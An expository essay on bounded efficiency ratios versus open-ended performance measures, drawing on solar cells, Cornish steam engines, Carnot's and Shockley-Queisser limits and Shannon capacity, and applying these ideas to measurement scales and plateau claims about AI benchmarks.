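# Efficiency Ratios with Ceilings and Open-Ended Performance Measures

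## Two kinds of performance measure

Engineers, economists and AI researchers use two broad kinds of measure for how well a technology works. Some are fractions of an ideal and cannot exceed that ideal. Others are amounts, such as speed or yearly output, whose definitions set no maximum. A solar panel shows the difference clearly because both kinds apply to it.

*1.2 Efficiency of Conversion*, a page from a Penn State course on solar power, calculates the efficiency of a panel with two square metres of cells. Bright sun delivers 1,000 watts to each square metre, so 2,000 watts of light fall on the panel. At its peak the panel produces 45 volts and 5 amperes, which multiply to 225 watts of electricity. Its efficiency is 225 divided by 2,000, or 11.25%.

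A short formula ties the two numbers together:

output = sunlight per square metre × area × efficiency

An owner who wants more electricity can increase any factor on the right. Better cells raise the efficiency, but it cannot exceed 100%, which would mean turning all the light into electricity. That limit is a little under nine times this panel's efficiency. Adding panels increases the area and therefore the output, which has no maximum. A second panel doubles the output to 450 watts, and a thousand panels produce 225 kilowatts, while the efficiency stays at 11.25%.

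The efficiency of solar panels has grown far less than the electricity they produce. *Photovoltaics and electricity*, from the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), reports that the average efficiency of panels on sale rose from under 10% in the mid-1980s to around 15% by 2015, and that the best panels now approach 25%, a gain of roughly two and a half times in forty years. Conventional silicon cells have little room left to improve, since Fraunhofer ISE (2026), a German solar research institute, puts their physical limit at 29.4%. EIA also reports that the electricity from large American solar plants rose from 6 million kilowatt-hours in 2004 to about 292 billion in 2025, more than 48,000 times as much. Someone who looked only at efficiency would have thought solar technology was nearly finished developing while its output was growing rapidly.

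Most of this growth came from buying more panels rather than improving them. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. A satellite designer with one square metre to fill cares about efficiency, while a country that wants to close its coal plants cares about kilowatt-hours.

### Ceilings and open ends

A *metric* is a rule that assigns a number to how well a system performs. A *bounded metric* has values that cannot pass some fixed number, even if nobody knows what it is. That number is called the *ceiling*, or the *floor* when low values are good, as with errors. A restaurant's average rating out of five stars is a bounded metric.

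An *efficiency ratio* is a bounded metric equal to what a system achieves divided by the most it could achieve. Examples are the panel's 11.25% and the share of parcels that a courier delivers on time. An *open-ended quantity* is a metric whose definition sets no maximum, such as kilowatt-hours a year or parcels per hour. It can still stop rising in practice, because land, money and customers can run out.

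A bounded metric limits the sum of all future gains. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve their own code, compares this to an exam scored out of a hundred, where a student can never gain more marks than the ones still missing. The paper infers that each further hour of study must return less than the hour before, which is too strong. A student whose marks rise from 10 to 25 to 50 over two hours gains more in the second hour than in the first. The ceiling forces gains to shrink eventually, but it does not determine when they start to shrink.

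A ceiling also doesn't determine where the curve ends up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) bases its treatment of bounded metrics on the standard theorem that a quantity that never falls and has an upper bound must settle toward some value. That value can be well below the highest one the definition allows. Our student may level off at 70 because the textbook is bad. So a bounded metric that never falls must eventually flatten, but a flat stretch alone doesn't prove that the ceiling is near.

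### Ranks, degrees and metres

"Flattening" and "slowing" describe the size of gains, and "twice as good" describes a ratio. Whether these terms mean anything depends on what kind of number the metric produces.

The usual way of classifying measures goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its members could not agree on what measurement was. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

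Rank in a race is an *ordinal* scale. It gives the order of finish but not the gaps between runners, so the winner may have led by a tenth of a second or by a minute. You could relabel first, second and third as 1, 10 and 500 and lose no information. Stevens's rule for ordinal scales allows any *order-preserving transformation*, meaning any change of scale that keeps the ranking, even if it changes the relative sizes of the gaps.

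Degrees Celsius form an *interval* scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios still are not. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

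Metres form a *ratio* scale. Zero metres means no length, and only the unit can change. Ten metres is twice as long as five metres, whether the lengths are given in metres, feet or inches.

Suppose the best system each year scores 10, then 20, then 28 on a test. The gains are 10 and 8, so progress is slowing. But if the test is only good for ranking, the squares of those scores are just as legitimate, because they keep the systems in the same order. The squares are 100, 400 and 784, with gains of 300 and 384, so progress is now speeding up. Saying that progress is slowing therefore requires at least an interval scale, and saying that one system is "twice as good" as another requires a ratio scale.

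Psychologists routinely average ordinal data, though strictly they shouldn't. Stevens conceded that this often leads to fruitful results and saw little point in outlawing it, but advised caution about the conclusions.

### Some terms from AI

Most current claims about AI progress concern *language models*, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and can then write, translate, summarise or answer questions. They store what they learn in a large number of adjustable values called weights.

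*Pretraining* is the first stage of building such a model and needs the most computation. The developer shows the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights so that it predicts text better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *pretraining loss* measures how badly the finished model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

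*Reinforcement learning* usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a person or program grades the attempts, and training rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The method is well suited to mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the answer.

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. Trained models can often solve harder problems if they work on them for longer, which uses more compute. Bengio and colleagues also use the word for chips and data centres.

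A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models, usually from 0 to 100%. The score is a sound count of correct answers, so 40 right answers are twice as many as 20. It is a much weaker measure of skill, because it depends on how many easy and hard questions the test's writer included. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) complains that people look for speed-ups and turning points in plots of benchmark scores over time, which is meaningless unless the scores have natural units, and most don't. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability, benchmark or otherwise, is a true interval scale. Part of the problem is that researchers often pick a metric because it ranks models correctly, and nobody requires the distances between scores to mean anything, as Fogelson and colleagues point out.

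An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's files, and to software that lets it plan and act over many steps with little human help.

Agents can be measured in the same two ways as the solar panel. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who both use agents to write code, and who may be using the same agent on the same day. One has to check the work at regular intervals, say after every few hours' worth of human labour, and wants each of those stretches to be correct. The share of correct stretches cannot pass 100%, so as agents improve this engineer will notice less and less difference between a very expensive model and a cheap one. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest task that an agent can finish with a tolerable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so this engineer can keep noticing improvements as long as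 agents keep improving.

### When the line goes flat

A plateau in a chart of AI scores can mean several things, which are easy to confuse.

The test may be *saturated*, meaning that the top scores are so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates the best systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks for language models and found saturation in nearly half of them. They define a benchmark as saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and are also approaching the benchmark's ceiling.

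Akhtar and colleagues call it *stagnation* when the leading models have similar scores somewhere below the ceiling. The cause might be noisy scoring, a test too coarse to detect real differences, flawed questions, or a limit in current models that a new method could later overcome. They acknowledge that stagnation is often hard to tell from saturation. Their own index can't fully separate the two because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. A benchmark with five models tied at 40% would be rated as saturated as one with five tied at 95%, so some of the benchmarks in that "nearly half" may be stagnant rather than saturated.

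A metric can also stay flat because the improvement comes from something it doesn't measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their overall capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is measured before that stage begins, so it could hardly have reflected that part of the gain. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use.

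The technology itself may also have stopped improving, or nearly so. Saying that it has is a *plateau claim*, which is about capability and not only about a score. One flat line is not enough to support this claim, because saturation, a blunt test or a metric aimed at the wrong stage would each produce the same flat line. The claim needs evidence of a standstill on metrics that still had room to improve and that track something people want from the technology. For solar power, flat efficiency would not be enough without evidence that panel prices had also stopped falling and panel lifespans had stopped increasing.

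Claims that AI has stalled are common, and they usually rest on a curve. On 10 November 2026 Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, relayed the finding of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI that scaling, which improves models by making them and their training bigger, is hitting limits. Ten days later the evaluation organisation METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Both findings can be true, because returns from one method can shrink while other methods improve capability, and models can become so good at a test that their scores approach its maximum. Bengio and colleagues list a plateau among the plausible outcomes for 2030, but anyone who announces one should be able to name the metric that went flat and show how much higher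 it could have gone.

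## Efficiency ratios and where their ceilings come from

An efficiency ratio usually has more than one ceiling. A solar panel's efficiency cannot exceed 100%, and a panel with ordinary silicon cells cannot exceed 29.4%. Cells that combine silicon with a second material can exceed 29.4%, and several already have.

An efficiency ratio can't exceed 100% because it is defined as a part divided by the whole. A law of nature can set a lower maximum for every possible machine. The assumptions behind a particular design can set an even lower maximum, which engineers can exceed by using a different design. People use "physical limit" for both of these lower maximums, so it helps to check which one they mean before concluding that a technology can't improve further.

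Even the 100% ceiling holds only if the ratio counts all the energy that goes in. An electric heat pump can deliver three kilowatt-hours of heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, which looks like an efficiency of 300% because the ratio leaves out the two kilowatt-hours that come from the outdoor air.

### Pounds of water per bushel of coal

Engineers rated steam engines for decades before anyone knew their efficiency had a ceiling. In the eighteenth century, the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, used steam engines to pump out water. Coal was expensive there, so mine owners wanted to know how much pumping they got for it. The engineer James Watt introduced a measure called *duty*, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot with one bushel (roughly 90 pounds) of coal.

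William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) gives the duty of fifteen older engines that the engineer John Smeaton surveyed at Newcastle in 1769. They averaged 5.59 million, with a high of 7.44 million and a low of 3.22 million. Watt's engines averaged 17 to 20 million.

Duty also determined what Watt earned. In 1778 a committee tested two old engines at the Poldice mine and found a duty of about 7.04 million. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine according to how far its new engine exceeded that standard. As Pole recounts, critics later complained that the standard left out Smeaton's improvements, which had raised duty by 40 or 50%. Compared with an engine that had those improvements, Watt's engines would have shown about twice the duty, rather than nearly three times.

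Duty worked well for comparing engines and setting fees, but it did not show how much better an engine could get. In 1798 the best engine of Watt's time, at the Herland mine, had a duty of 27 million. Watt inspected it, pronounced it perfect and said no further improvement could be expected.

In about 1811 a group of Cornish mine owners hired Captain Joel Lean to inspect their engines and publish each one's duty every month. One Boulton and Watt engine, at the Stray Park mine, doubled its duty from 16 to 32 million within about three years of its first inspection. The average duty of the inspected engines rose from 19.5 million in 1813 to 48.7 million in 1838. The best engine reached 91.7 million in 1835, more than three times the figure Watt had thought perfect. Most of the gain came from a long series of small improvements.

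Arthur Woolf, who built engines with two cylinders, made the opposite mistake. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), he believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch could expand twentyfold before falling to atmospheric pressure, and steam at 30 pounds thirtyfold. The real expansion is far smaller, so Woolf made the high-pressure cylinder much too small. When the engine failed, he kept the theory and searched for a nonexistent leak in the pistons.

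### Carnot's limit

In *Reflections on the motive power of heat* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that an engine gets work out of heat only by letting the heat pass from something hot to something cold. In a steam engine, these are the boiler and the condenser, where the used steam turns back into water. The ceiling on how much work a given amount of heat can do depends on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else.

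The argument relies on an imaginary engine that is perfectly reversible. If you run it backwards and give it back the work it produced, it returns all the heat to the hot side. In modern terms, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose the reversible engine takes 100 joules of heat from the boiler, turns 27 into work and passes the other 73 to the condenser. In reverse, it uses 27 joules of work to take 73 joules from the condenser and put 100 back into the boiler.
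2. Now suppose somebody builds a better engine, which gets 30 joules of work from the same 100 joules of heat and passes only 70 to the condenser.
3. Use 27 of those 30 joules to run the reversible engine backwards. The boiler gets all its heat back, and 3 joules of work are left over.
4. Those 3 joules have come out of the condenser, which gained 70 joules and lost 73. The two engines together are producing work just by cooling one object.

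A ship with such a pair of engines could cross the ocean without fuel, using only heat from the seawater. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, so the better engine can't exist.

The modern formula for the ceiling is:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

Dividing one temperature by another requires a ratio scale, so both must be in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. Adding 273 to a Celsius temperature converts it to kelvin.

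A good Cornish engine of the 1840s had a boiler at about 140°C (413 K) and a condenser at about 30°C (303 K). The maximum efficiency between those temperatures is 1 − 303/413, or about 27%, so even an ideal engine would send the other 73% of the heat to the condenser.

The formula is a law of nature, but the 27% ceiling depends on the boiler's temperature. With steam at 600°C and the same condenser, the ceiling is 65%. It would reach 100% only with an infinitely hot boiler or a condenser at absolute zero.

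### From duty to a percentage

Once engineers had a theoretical maximum, they could divide an engine's duty by it. Carnot first attempted this near the end of the *Reflections*. According to his figures, the best Cornish engines raised 65 million pounds of water by one foot per bushel of coal, or 195 cubic metres by one metre per kilogram. He estimated that a perfect engine could raise 3,920 cubic metres, so the best engines in the world were achieving one twentieth of what was possible.

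Carnot's ceiling was too high because he assumed that heat passes through an engine without being used up, as water passes through a mill. In fact, an engine converts some of the heat into work. The heat from his kilogram of fuel could raise only about 2,990 cubic metres of water even if all of it became work, so his maximum was about 30% more than the energy available. With his temperatures of 1,000°C and 0°C, the modern formula allows about 2,350 cubic metres, which is about twelve times what the best engines of the time achieved.

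William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made a more careful comparison in *Account of Carnot's Theory of the Motive Power of Heat* (1849). He used realistic temperatures of 140°C and 30°C and new measurements of steam, and expressed each engine's work as a percentage of its "theoretical duty".

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of theoretical duty |
|---|---|---|
| Fowey Consols mine, test reported in 1845 | 125 | 57.5% |
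| Taylor's engine, United Mines, regular work in 1840 | 98 | 45% |
| Average good Cornish engine | 55 | 25% |
| Common engine burning 12 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour | 15.5 | 8.6% |

These figures give a theoretical duty of about 218 million. Watt's "perfect" engine at Herland had reached about an eighth of that. The comparison is a little unfair because Watt's boilers were cooler, which lowered the ceiling, but there was clearly a lot left to gain.

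Thomson still shared Carnot's assumption about heat, with some reservations, and it made the ceiling about 18% too high. By the modern formula, the Fowey Consols engine reached about 68% of its maximum in that test, instead of 57.5%. Correcting an ideal can change a ratio to it, but doesn't change the engine's duty, which is a plain count of pounds and bushels.

The 68% describes how well the engine used its own temperatures. Engines with a 140° boiler were running out of room to improve, but the figure is a poor guide to the future of heat engines because a hotter engine has a higher ceiling. Thomson pointed out that most of the drop in temperature, from the burning coal down to the boiler, did no work. He therefore recommended making boilers as hot as was safe, and noted that an engine using hot air could run hotter than steam allowed at the time.

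### The limit for a solar cell with one junction

Solar cells have a ceiling of this conditional kind too, and engineers have already passed it.

A solar cell contains a *semiconductor*, a material whose electrons stay in place until they gain enough energy to move freely. The minimum energy needed to free an electron is the material's *band gap*. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV), a unit suited to single particles, and silicon's band gap is about 1.1 eV. Light arrives in packets of energy called photons, and a blue photon carries more energy than a red one. The cell collects its current at a *junction*, the boundary between two differently treated layers of the semiconductor.

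In 1961 the physicists William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the highest possible efficiency of a cell with one junction. They assumed an otherwise flawless cell and counted the losses that remained:

1. **Photons with too little energy.** An infrared photon of 0.9 eV can't free an electron in silicon, so the cell gets no electricity from it.
2. **Photons with too much energy.** A green photon carries about 2.3 eV, but it frees only one electron, which soon settles down to the 1.1 eV of the gap. The other 1.2 eV, more than half of the photon's energy, becomes heat.
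3. **Recombination.** Some freed electrons drop back into place before they leave the cell and give off light. Better manufacturing can't stop this completely, because any material that absorbs a given colour of light must also emit it.

Reducing one of the first two losses increases the other, because a smaller band gap lets the cell use more photons but wastes more of each photon's energy. *Photo-physics of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Semiconductor Thin Films* (2023) gives the best compromise as a gap of 1.34 eV, where the maximum efficiency is 33.7%. It puts the loss from recombination at approximately 10%.

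The calculated efficiency limit for a single-junction solar cell varies slightly with the assumptions. Shockley and Queisser treated the Sun as a blackbody at 6,000 kelvin and got 30%. *Theoretical Limits of Photovoltaics Efficiency and Possible Improvements* (2014) gives a maximum of 33.3% at a band gap of 1.14 eV, and a limit of about 30% for any gap between 0.91 and 1.57 eV. Many materials fall in that range, so searching for one with the ideal gap would gain little.

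Silicon's band gap is close to the best value, but silicon has another loss. An electron that drops back can pass its energy to a second electron instead of giving off light, and that energy ends up as heat. This is the main reason silicon's limit is lower, at 29.4% according to Fraunhofer ISE. Researchers have revised this figure over the years. *Characterization and optimization of high-efficiency crystalline silicon solar cells* (2024) cites a 2005 paper about "the 29% limit" and two later ones with "reassessment" in their titles.

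Real cells have reached 96% of this limit. In September 2026, the Chinese manufacturer Longi set a record of 28.29%, and a German institute confirmed the measurement (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*).

Recent gains in the silicon cell efficiency record have been small. A group led by Martin Green at the University of New South Wales has published tables of record efficiencies since 1993, and Green (2025) lists only results that an independent laboratory has confirmed. According to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026), the silicon record rose from 27.81% to 27.9% and then to 28.1% over three successive editions.

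This close to a ceiling, how a cell is measured matters as much as how it is engineered. Testers covered the edges of the 28.1% cell, so the measurement excluded both the light and the losses there. Another Longi cell, measured over its whole area, reached 27.8%. That 0.3-point difference is larger than the increase from 28.1% to the latest record. Some of it may reflect a real difference between the two cells, but a reader comparing a covered cell with an uncovered one could easily mistake a change of method for a year of progress.

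### Stacked cells

Shockley and Queisser's 33.7% limit applies to a cell with one junction. A *tandem* cell has more than one because it stacks cells with different band gaps.

Suppose the top layer has a gap of 1.7 eV and the bottom layer is silicon, with a gap of 1.1 eV. The top layer absorbs the green photon of 2.3 eV and loses 0.6 eV as heat, half of what silicon would lose. A red photon of 1.6 eV passes through the top layer because it doesn't have enough energy to free an electron there. Silicon then absorbs it and loses 0.5 eV as heat. The tandem still uses every photon that silicon alone could use, and it loses less energy as heat from photons above 1.7 eV.

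The most successful material for the top layer has been perovskite, a family of crystals whose band gap chemists can adjust by changing the ingredients. Longi reached 33.9% with a perovskite-silicon tandem in November 2023, just above the single-junction limit. By July 2026 the record was 35.5% (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*).

These are laboratory records, often set by tiny cells. The 35.2% in Green's latest tables came from a cell of one square centimetre, while a tandem panel of 1.7 square metres reached 29.4%. The panel's efficiency equals the theoretical limit for a silicon cell and exceeds the 26.4% of the best large silicon panel in the same tables. The drop with size is even larger for perovskite without silicon, from 28.0% for a cell of 0.05 square centimetres to 19.3% for a panel of 0.72 square metres, according to pv magazine.

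Shockley and Queisser calculated the efficiency limit for a solar cell with one band gap. Engineers dropped that assumption when they built tandem cells, which have layers with different band gaps. This doesn't contradict the original calculation, because each layer still loses energy in the ways Shockley and Queisser described.

A solar cell therefore has a whole series of ceilings:

| What the calculation assumes | Maximum efficiency | Where the ceiling comes from |
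|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the meaning of "efficiency" | 100% | Definition |
| The Sun at about 5,800 kelvin and the cell at 300 | About 95% | Carnot's law |
| An unlimited number of stacked junctions, with lenses or mirrors concentrating the light | About 87% | Law, applied to an idealised stack |
| One junction in ordinary sunlight | 33.7% | Design |
| One junction made of silicon | 29.4% | Design and material |

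Adding junctions raises the limit towards 87%. Fraunhofer ISE built a four-junction cell that reached 47.6% under concentrated sunlight in 2022. Such cells are expensive. The 47.6% isn't directly comparable with Longi's 35.5% because the conditions differ from those for ordinary panels.

The efficiency limit for a single-junction solar cell depends on whether the sunlight is concentrated. Some researchers had suggested that cells built from tiny structures, such as nanowires, might exceed the limit. Xu and Gong (2014), in *The Shockley-Queisser limit for nanostructured solar cells*, calculated a maximum of 42% for these cells. That is higher than the limit for a flat cell in ordinary sunlight, but no higher than Shockley and Queisser's method gives for a flat cell under concentrated light.

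Zhou, Karani and colleagues (2021), in *Photonically-confined solar cells*, propose trapping the light that recombination produces inside the cell, since recombination is a loss partly because that light escapes. They calculate that this could raise silicon's limit to 49%. The result is theoretical, and the best silicon cells remain below 29%, so it would be premature to put 49% in the table. Still, some physicists dispute an assumption behind even the recombination loss, which the classical argument treats as unavoidable.

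### How much room is left

A device with efficiency *e* turns a fraction *e* of its input into output. At the ceiling, it would turn all of its input into output, so its output from the same input can grow by at most a factor of 1/*e*.

| Efficiency | Largest possible gain in output from the same input |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times |
| 95% | 1.05 times |

Raising a device's efficiency from 25% to 50% doubles its output from the same input, and later efficiency improvements can at most double it again. At 95%, further improvements can add only about 5% to the output.

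If the real ceiling is lower than 100%, the remaining factor of improvement is that ceiling divided by the current efficiency. Longi's silicon record of 28.29% leaves a factor of 3.5 below 100%, but only 1.04 below silicon's limit of 29.4%. For plain silicon cells, 1.04 is the right factor, because 3.5 doesn't take that limit into account. But 1.04 would have been a poor forecast for solar cells in general, since the tandem record is already 25% higher than the silicon one.

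The same arithmetic shows where a larger system can still improve, even when one of its parts is nearly perfect. In a power station, for example, the boiler might pass 90% of the fuel's heat to the steam, the turbine might turn 45% of that heat into motion, and the generator might turn 98% of the motion into electricity. Multiplying the three gives an overall efficiency of 39.7%. A perfect generator would raise this to only 40.5%. Improving the turbine from 45% to 50% would raise it to 44.1%, and with steam at 600°C, Carnot's limit allows a turbine efficiency of up to 65%.

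Raising an engine's efficiency closer to its ceiling may not be worthwhile. Carnot warned in the *Reflections* that the search for perfect fuel economy could do more harm than good. An engine also has to be safe, strong, durable, compact and cheap to install, and fuel economy often matters less than these.

### Halving the waste

Near the ceiling, a small increase in output can mean a large proportional cut in waste. If a power converter, a device that changes the voltage of electricity, takes in 1,000 kilowatts at 98% efficiency, it delivers 980 kilowatts and gives off 20 as heat. At 99% it delivers 990 and gives off 10, so output rises by about 1% and heat falls by half.

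The electricity bill will barely change, but the building will need only half as much cooling equipment.

Lower losses can also allow more output when cooling is the limit. Suppose the cooling system can remove no more than 20 kilowatts of heat. The 98% converter can then take in 1,000 kilowatts and deliver 980. A larger converter at 99% can take in 2,000 kilowatts before it gives off the same 20 kilowatts of heat, and it delivers 1,980. The extra percentage point of efficiency roughly doubles the power that the building can deliver.

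Improving the converter further, from 99% to 99.5%, would halve the heat again but add only about half a per cent to the output from the same input. Each further halving of the heat adds about half as much output as the one before, but still halves the cooling needed. The same arithmetic applies to error rates.

How much attention wasted energy deserves depends on the expense or harm it causes. The sunlight that a rooftop panel fails to convert mostly warms the roof, as it would without the panel, so the owner can ignore it and measure only the kilowatt-hours produced.

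## Open-ended quantities and the limits they still have

A shorter version of the solar panel formula applies to any machine that converts one thing into another:

output = efficiency × input

Suppose an electric pump turns 90% of its electricity into useful work. A perfect pump would do only 11% more work with the same electricity. The owner could instead run 32 of the original pumps and get 32 times the work, but this would also cost 32 times as much unless pumps and electricity get cheaper. Costs like these often stop an open-ended quantity from growing long before it reaches any physical limit.

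### Cheaper solar panels, and more of them

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) shows that the efficiency of commercial silicon panels rose from about 17% to just under 25% in the past ten years, a gain of nearly one half. It also gives a growth rate for the world market of about 27% a year, which compounds to almost elevenfold over a decade. Getting eleven times as many watts from panels that are one and a half times as efficient requires more than seven times the panel area.

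Future efficiency gains will add less to solar panel output than past gains did. ITRPV (2026), a yearly roadmap by solar manufacturers and research institutes, lists the most efficient mass-produced type of panel at 24.1% and forecasts that ordinary silicon panels will reach up to 26.3% within ten years, which would raise output per square metre by 9%. Reaching silicon's limit of 29.4% would raise it by 22% from today's level, though tandem panels can exceed that limit.

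The quantity of panels in use grew by more than that in 2025 alone, when it rose by 30%. IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 2,960 gigawatts at the end of that year, of which about 690 were new. A gigawatt is a billion watts, here measured as output in bright sun.

Falling prices made this possible. ITRPV gives the average panel price at the end of 2025 as 9 US cents per watt. It also finds that since 1976 the price has fallen by about 26% each time the total ever shipped has doubled:

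price after *n* doublings = starting price × 0.74ⁿ

Manufacturers had shipped 3,178 gigawatts by the end of 2025. If the pattern holds, the price will fall to 6.7 cents when that total doubles and to 4.9 cents when it doubles again. At the 2025 pace of 706 gigawatts a year, the first doubling would take four and a half years and the second another nine. A steady learning rate therefore produces slower and slower price cuts unless annual sales keep growing.

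More efficient panels also help lower the price, because they need less glass, aluminium and land per watt. The cost of whole installations has fallen about eightfold since 2010, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026).

Growth of this kind can still stall for reasons unrelated to physical limits. Shipments barely grew in 2025, from 703 to 706 gigawatts, and the price rose by about a cent, which ITRPV attributes to new regulation of the Chinese market. IEA PVPS nonetheless counted 15% more installations than in 2024. Shipments and installations can differ because panels spend time in warehouses and in transit. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports a forecast by the analysts GlobalData that yearly installations will fall in 2026, because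 of policy changes in China, the United States and Pakistan, and recover from 2027.

Even the total solar capacity is uncertain. The renewable energy agency counts about 2,393 gigawatts, ITRPV 2,844, and the trade body SolarPower Europe more than 3,000, as PV Tech reports. The highest and lowest estimates differ by about 600 gigawatts, or roughly one year of new panels.

### Shannon's limit on a noisy link

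Communications engineers pushed one efficiency ratio almost to its ceiling, and the amount of data they could send kept growing anyway.

Noise on a radio or telephone link flips some of the *bits*, the ones and zeros that make up a message. An *error-correcting code* adds extra bits so that the receiver can find and correct the flipped ones. The simplest code sends every bit three times, and the receiver accepts whichever value appears most often. This corrects any single error among the three copies, but it cuts the useful data rate to a third. Sending more copies would reduce errors further, but making errors ever rarer this way seemed to require ever slower transmission.

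In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that it doesn't. Every noisy link has a maximum rate, its *capacity*. Below that rate, a suitable code can make errors as rare as you like without slowing the link any further. Above it, no code can make the link reliable. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, give the formula for the standard case, in which the noise is random and spread evenly over all frequencies:

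capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

*Bandwidth* is the width of the frequency range the link uses. If a link has a bandwidth of one million hertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, its capacity is one million times the base-2 logarithm of 16 (1 + 15), or 4 million bits a second. A code that delivers 3.6 million bits a second is at 90% of capacity, so a better code can increase the rate by at most about 11%.

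Raising the capacity itself takes more power or more bandwidth. Doubling it with power alone would require a signal 255 times as strong as the noise, which means 17 times the transmitter power. Doubling both the bandwidth and the power also doubles the capacity, and takes far less power. If the power stays the same, doubling the bandwidth raises the capacity to only about 6.2 million bits a second, because a wider band lets in more noise. At that power, no amount of bandwidth can raise the capacity above about 21.6 million bits a second. Bandwidth has no maximum in its definition, but the gains from increasing it are limited when another input, such as power, stays fixed.

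### "Coding is dead"

Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not show how to build practical ones. Engineers measure how far a code falls short of Shannon's limit in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is a doubling of power and 10 dB is a tenfold increase. Without any code, sending bits with one error in 100,000 takes about six times Shannon's minimum power, a gap of about 7.8 dB.

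In the early 1970s, some coding theorists thought their field had run its course. The workshop that became famous for this view took place in St. Petersburg, Florida, in April 1971, according to Costello and Forney, though Forney remembers it as 1970 in *The Viterbi Algorithm*. No written record seems to survive. Forney recalls that Ned Weldon and other speakers worried publicly that coding theory had reached a dead end. Bob Lucky, an engineer who attended, remembered Weldon complaining that coding theorists were a small, inbred group cut off from reality, and illustrating this with a slide of rats in a crowded pen.

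Codes had not come close to Shannon's limit, and neither recollection includes a claim that they had. In 1968 and 1969 Jerry Heller, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, simulated a practical code that saved about 6 dB compared with no code. The greatest possible saving for a link with unlimited bandwidth was about 11.2 dB, so roughly 5 dB remained, or a factor of three in power.

Costello and Forney suggest that only one family of codes had reached diminishing returns, the one mathematicians built with algebra to make valid messages as different from each other as possible. Irwin Jacobs gave another answer at the workshop when he stood up in the back row, waved an integrated circuit and said, "This is the future of coding." By 2006, electronics had become about a million times faster, and engineers could use decoding methods that would have been hopeless in 1971.

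The biggest step came in 1993, when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented *turbo codes*. A turbo encoder sends the message with two sets of check bits, one computed from the message in its original order and the other from the message in a scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set. Each decoder estimates how likely each bit is to be a one and passes the new information to the other, and they repeat this exchange many times. The results were so good that many experts assumed they contained a 3 dB error.

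Researchers then rediscovered *low-density parity-check* (LDPC) codes, which use many checks that each cover only a few bits. Robert Gallager had worked out the codes and a way to decode them by 1962, but they were too complex for the computers of the time, and almost everybody forgot them for more than thirty years.

| Method | Gap to Shannon's limit | Power used, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
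| No code | 7.8 dB | 6.0 |
| Code for the Galileo spacecraft, after 1992 | About 2 dB | 1.6 |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 |
| LDPC code, simulated | 0.040 dB | 1.009 |
| LDPC code, theoretical threshold | 0.0045 dB | 1.001 |

The rows use somewhat different data rates and error rates, so small differences between them mean little. The simulated LDPC code worked on blocks of ten million bits. At a million bits a second, a block would take ten seconds to arrive, which is acceptable for a space probe but too long for a phone call. Shorter codes still had some room to improve, but the best codes for this kind of link had nearly reached Shannon's limit.

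### Where the wireless data came from

Andrews, Zhang and colleagues (2015) report in *Are We Approaching the Fundamental Limits of Wireless Network Densification?* that the data rate of a single wireless link had doubled about every two years since the first mobile phones, and as often as every year in the decade up to 2015.

Shannon's formula limits the capacity of a single link. *Design Considerations for a 5G Network Architecture* (2017) writes the capacity of a network as the sum of that formula over all its channels and cells (a *cell* is the area that one base station serves). Shannon's proof does not limit the number of terms in this sum.

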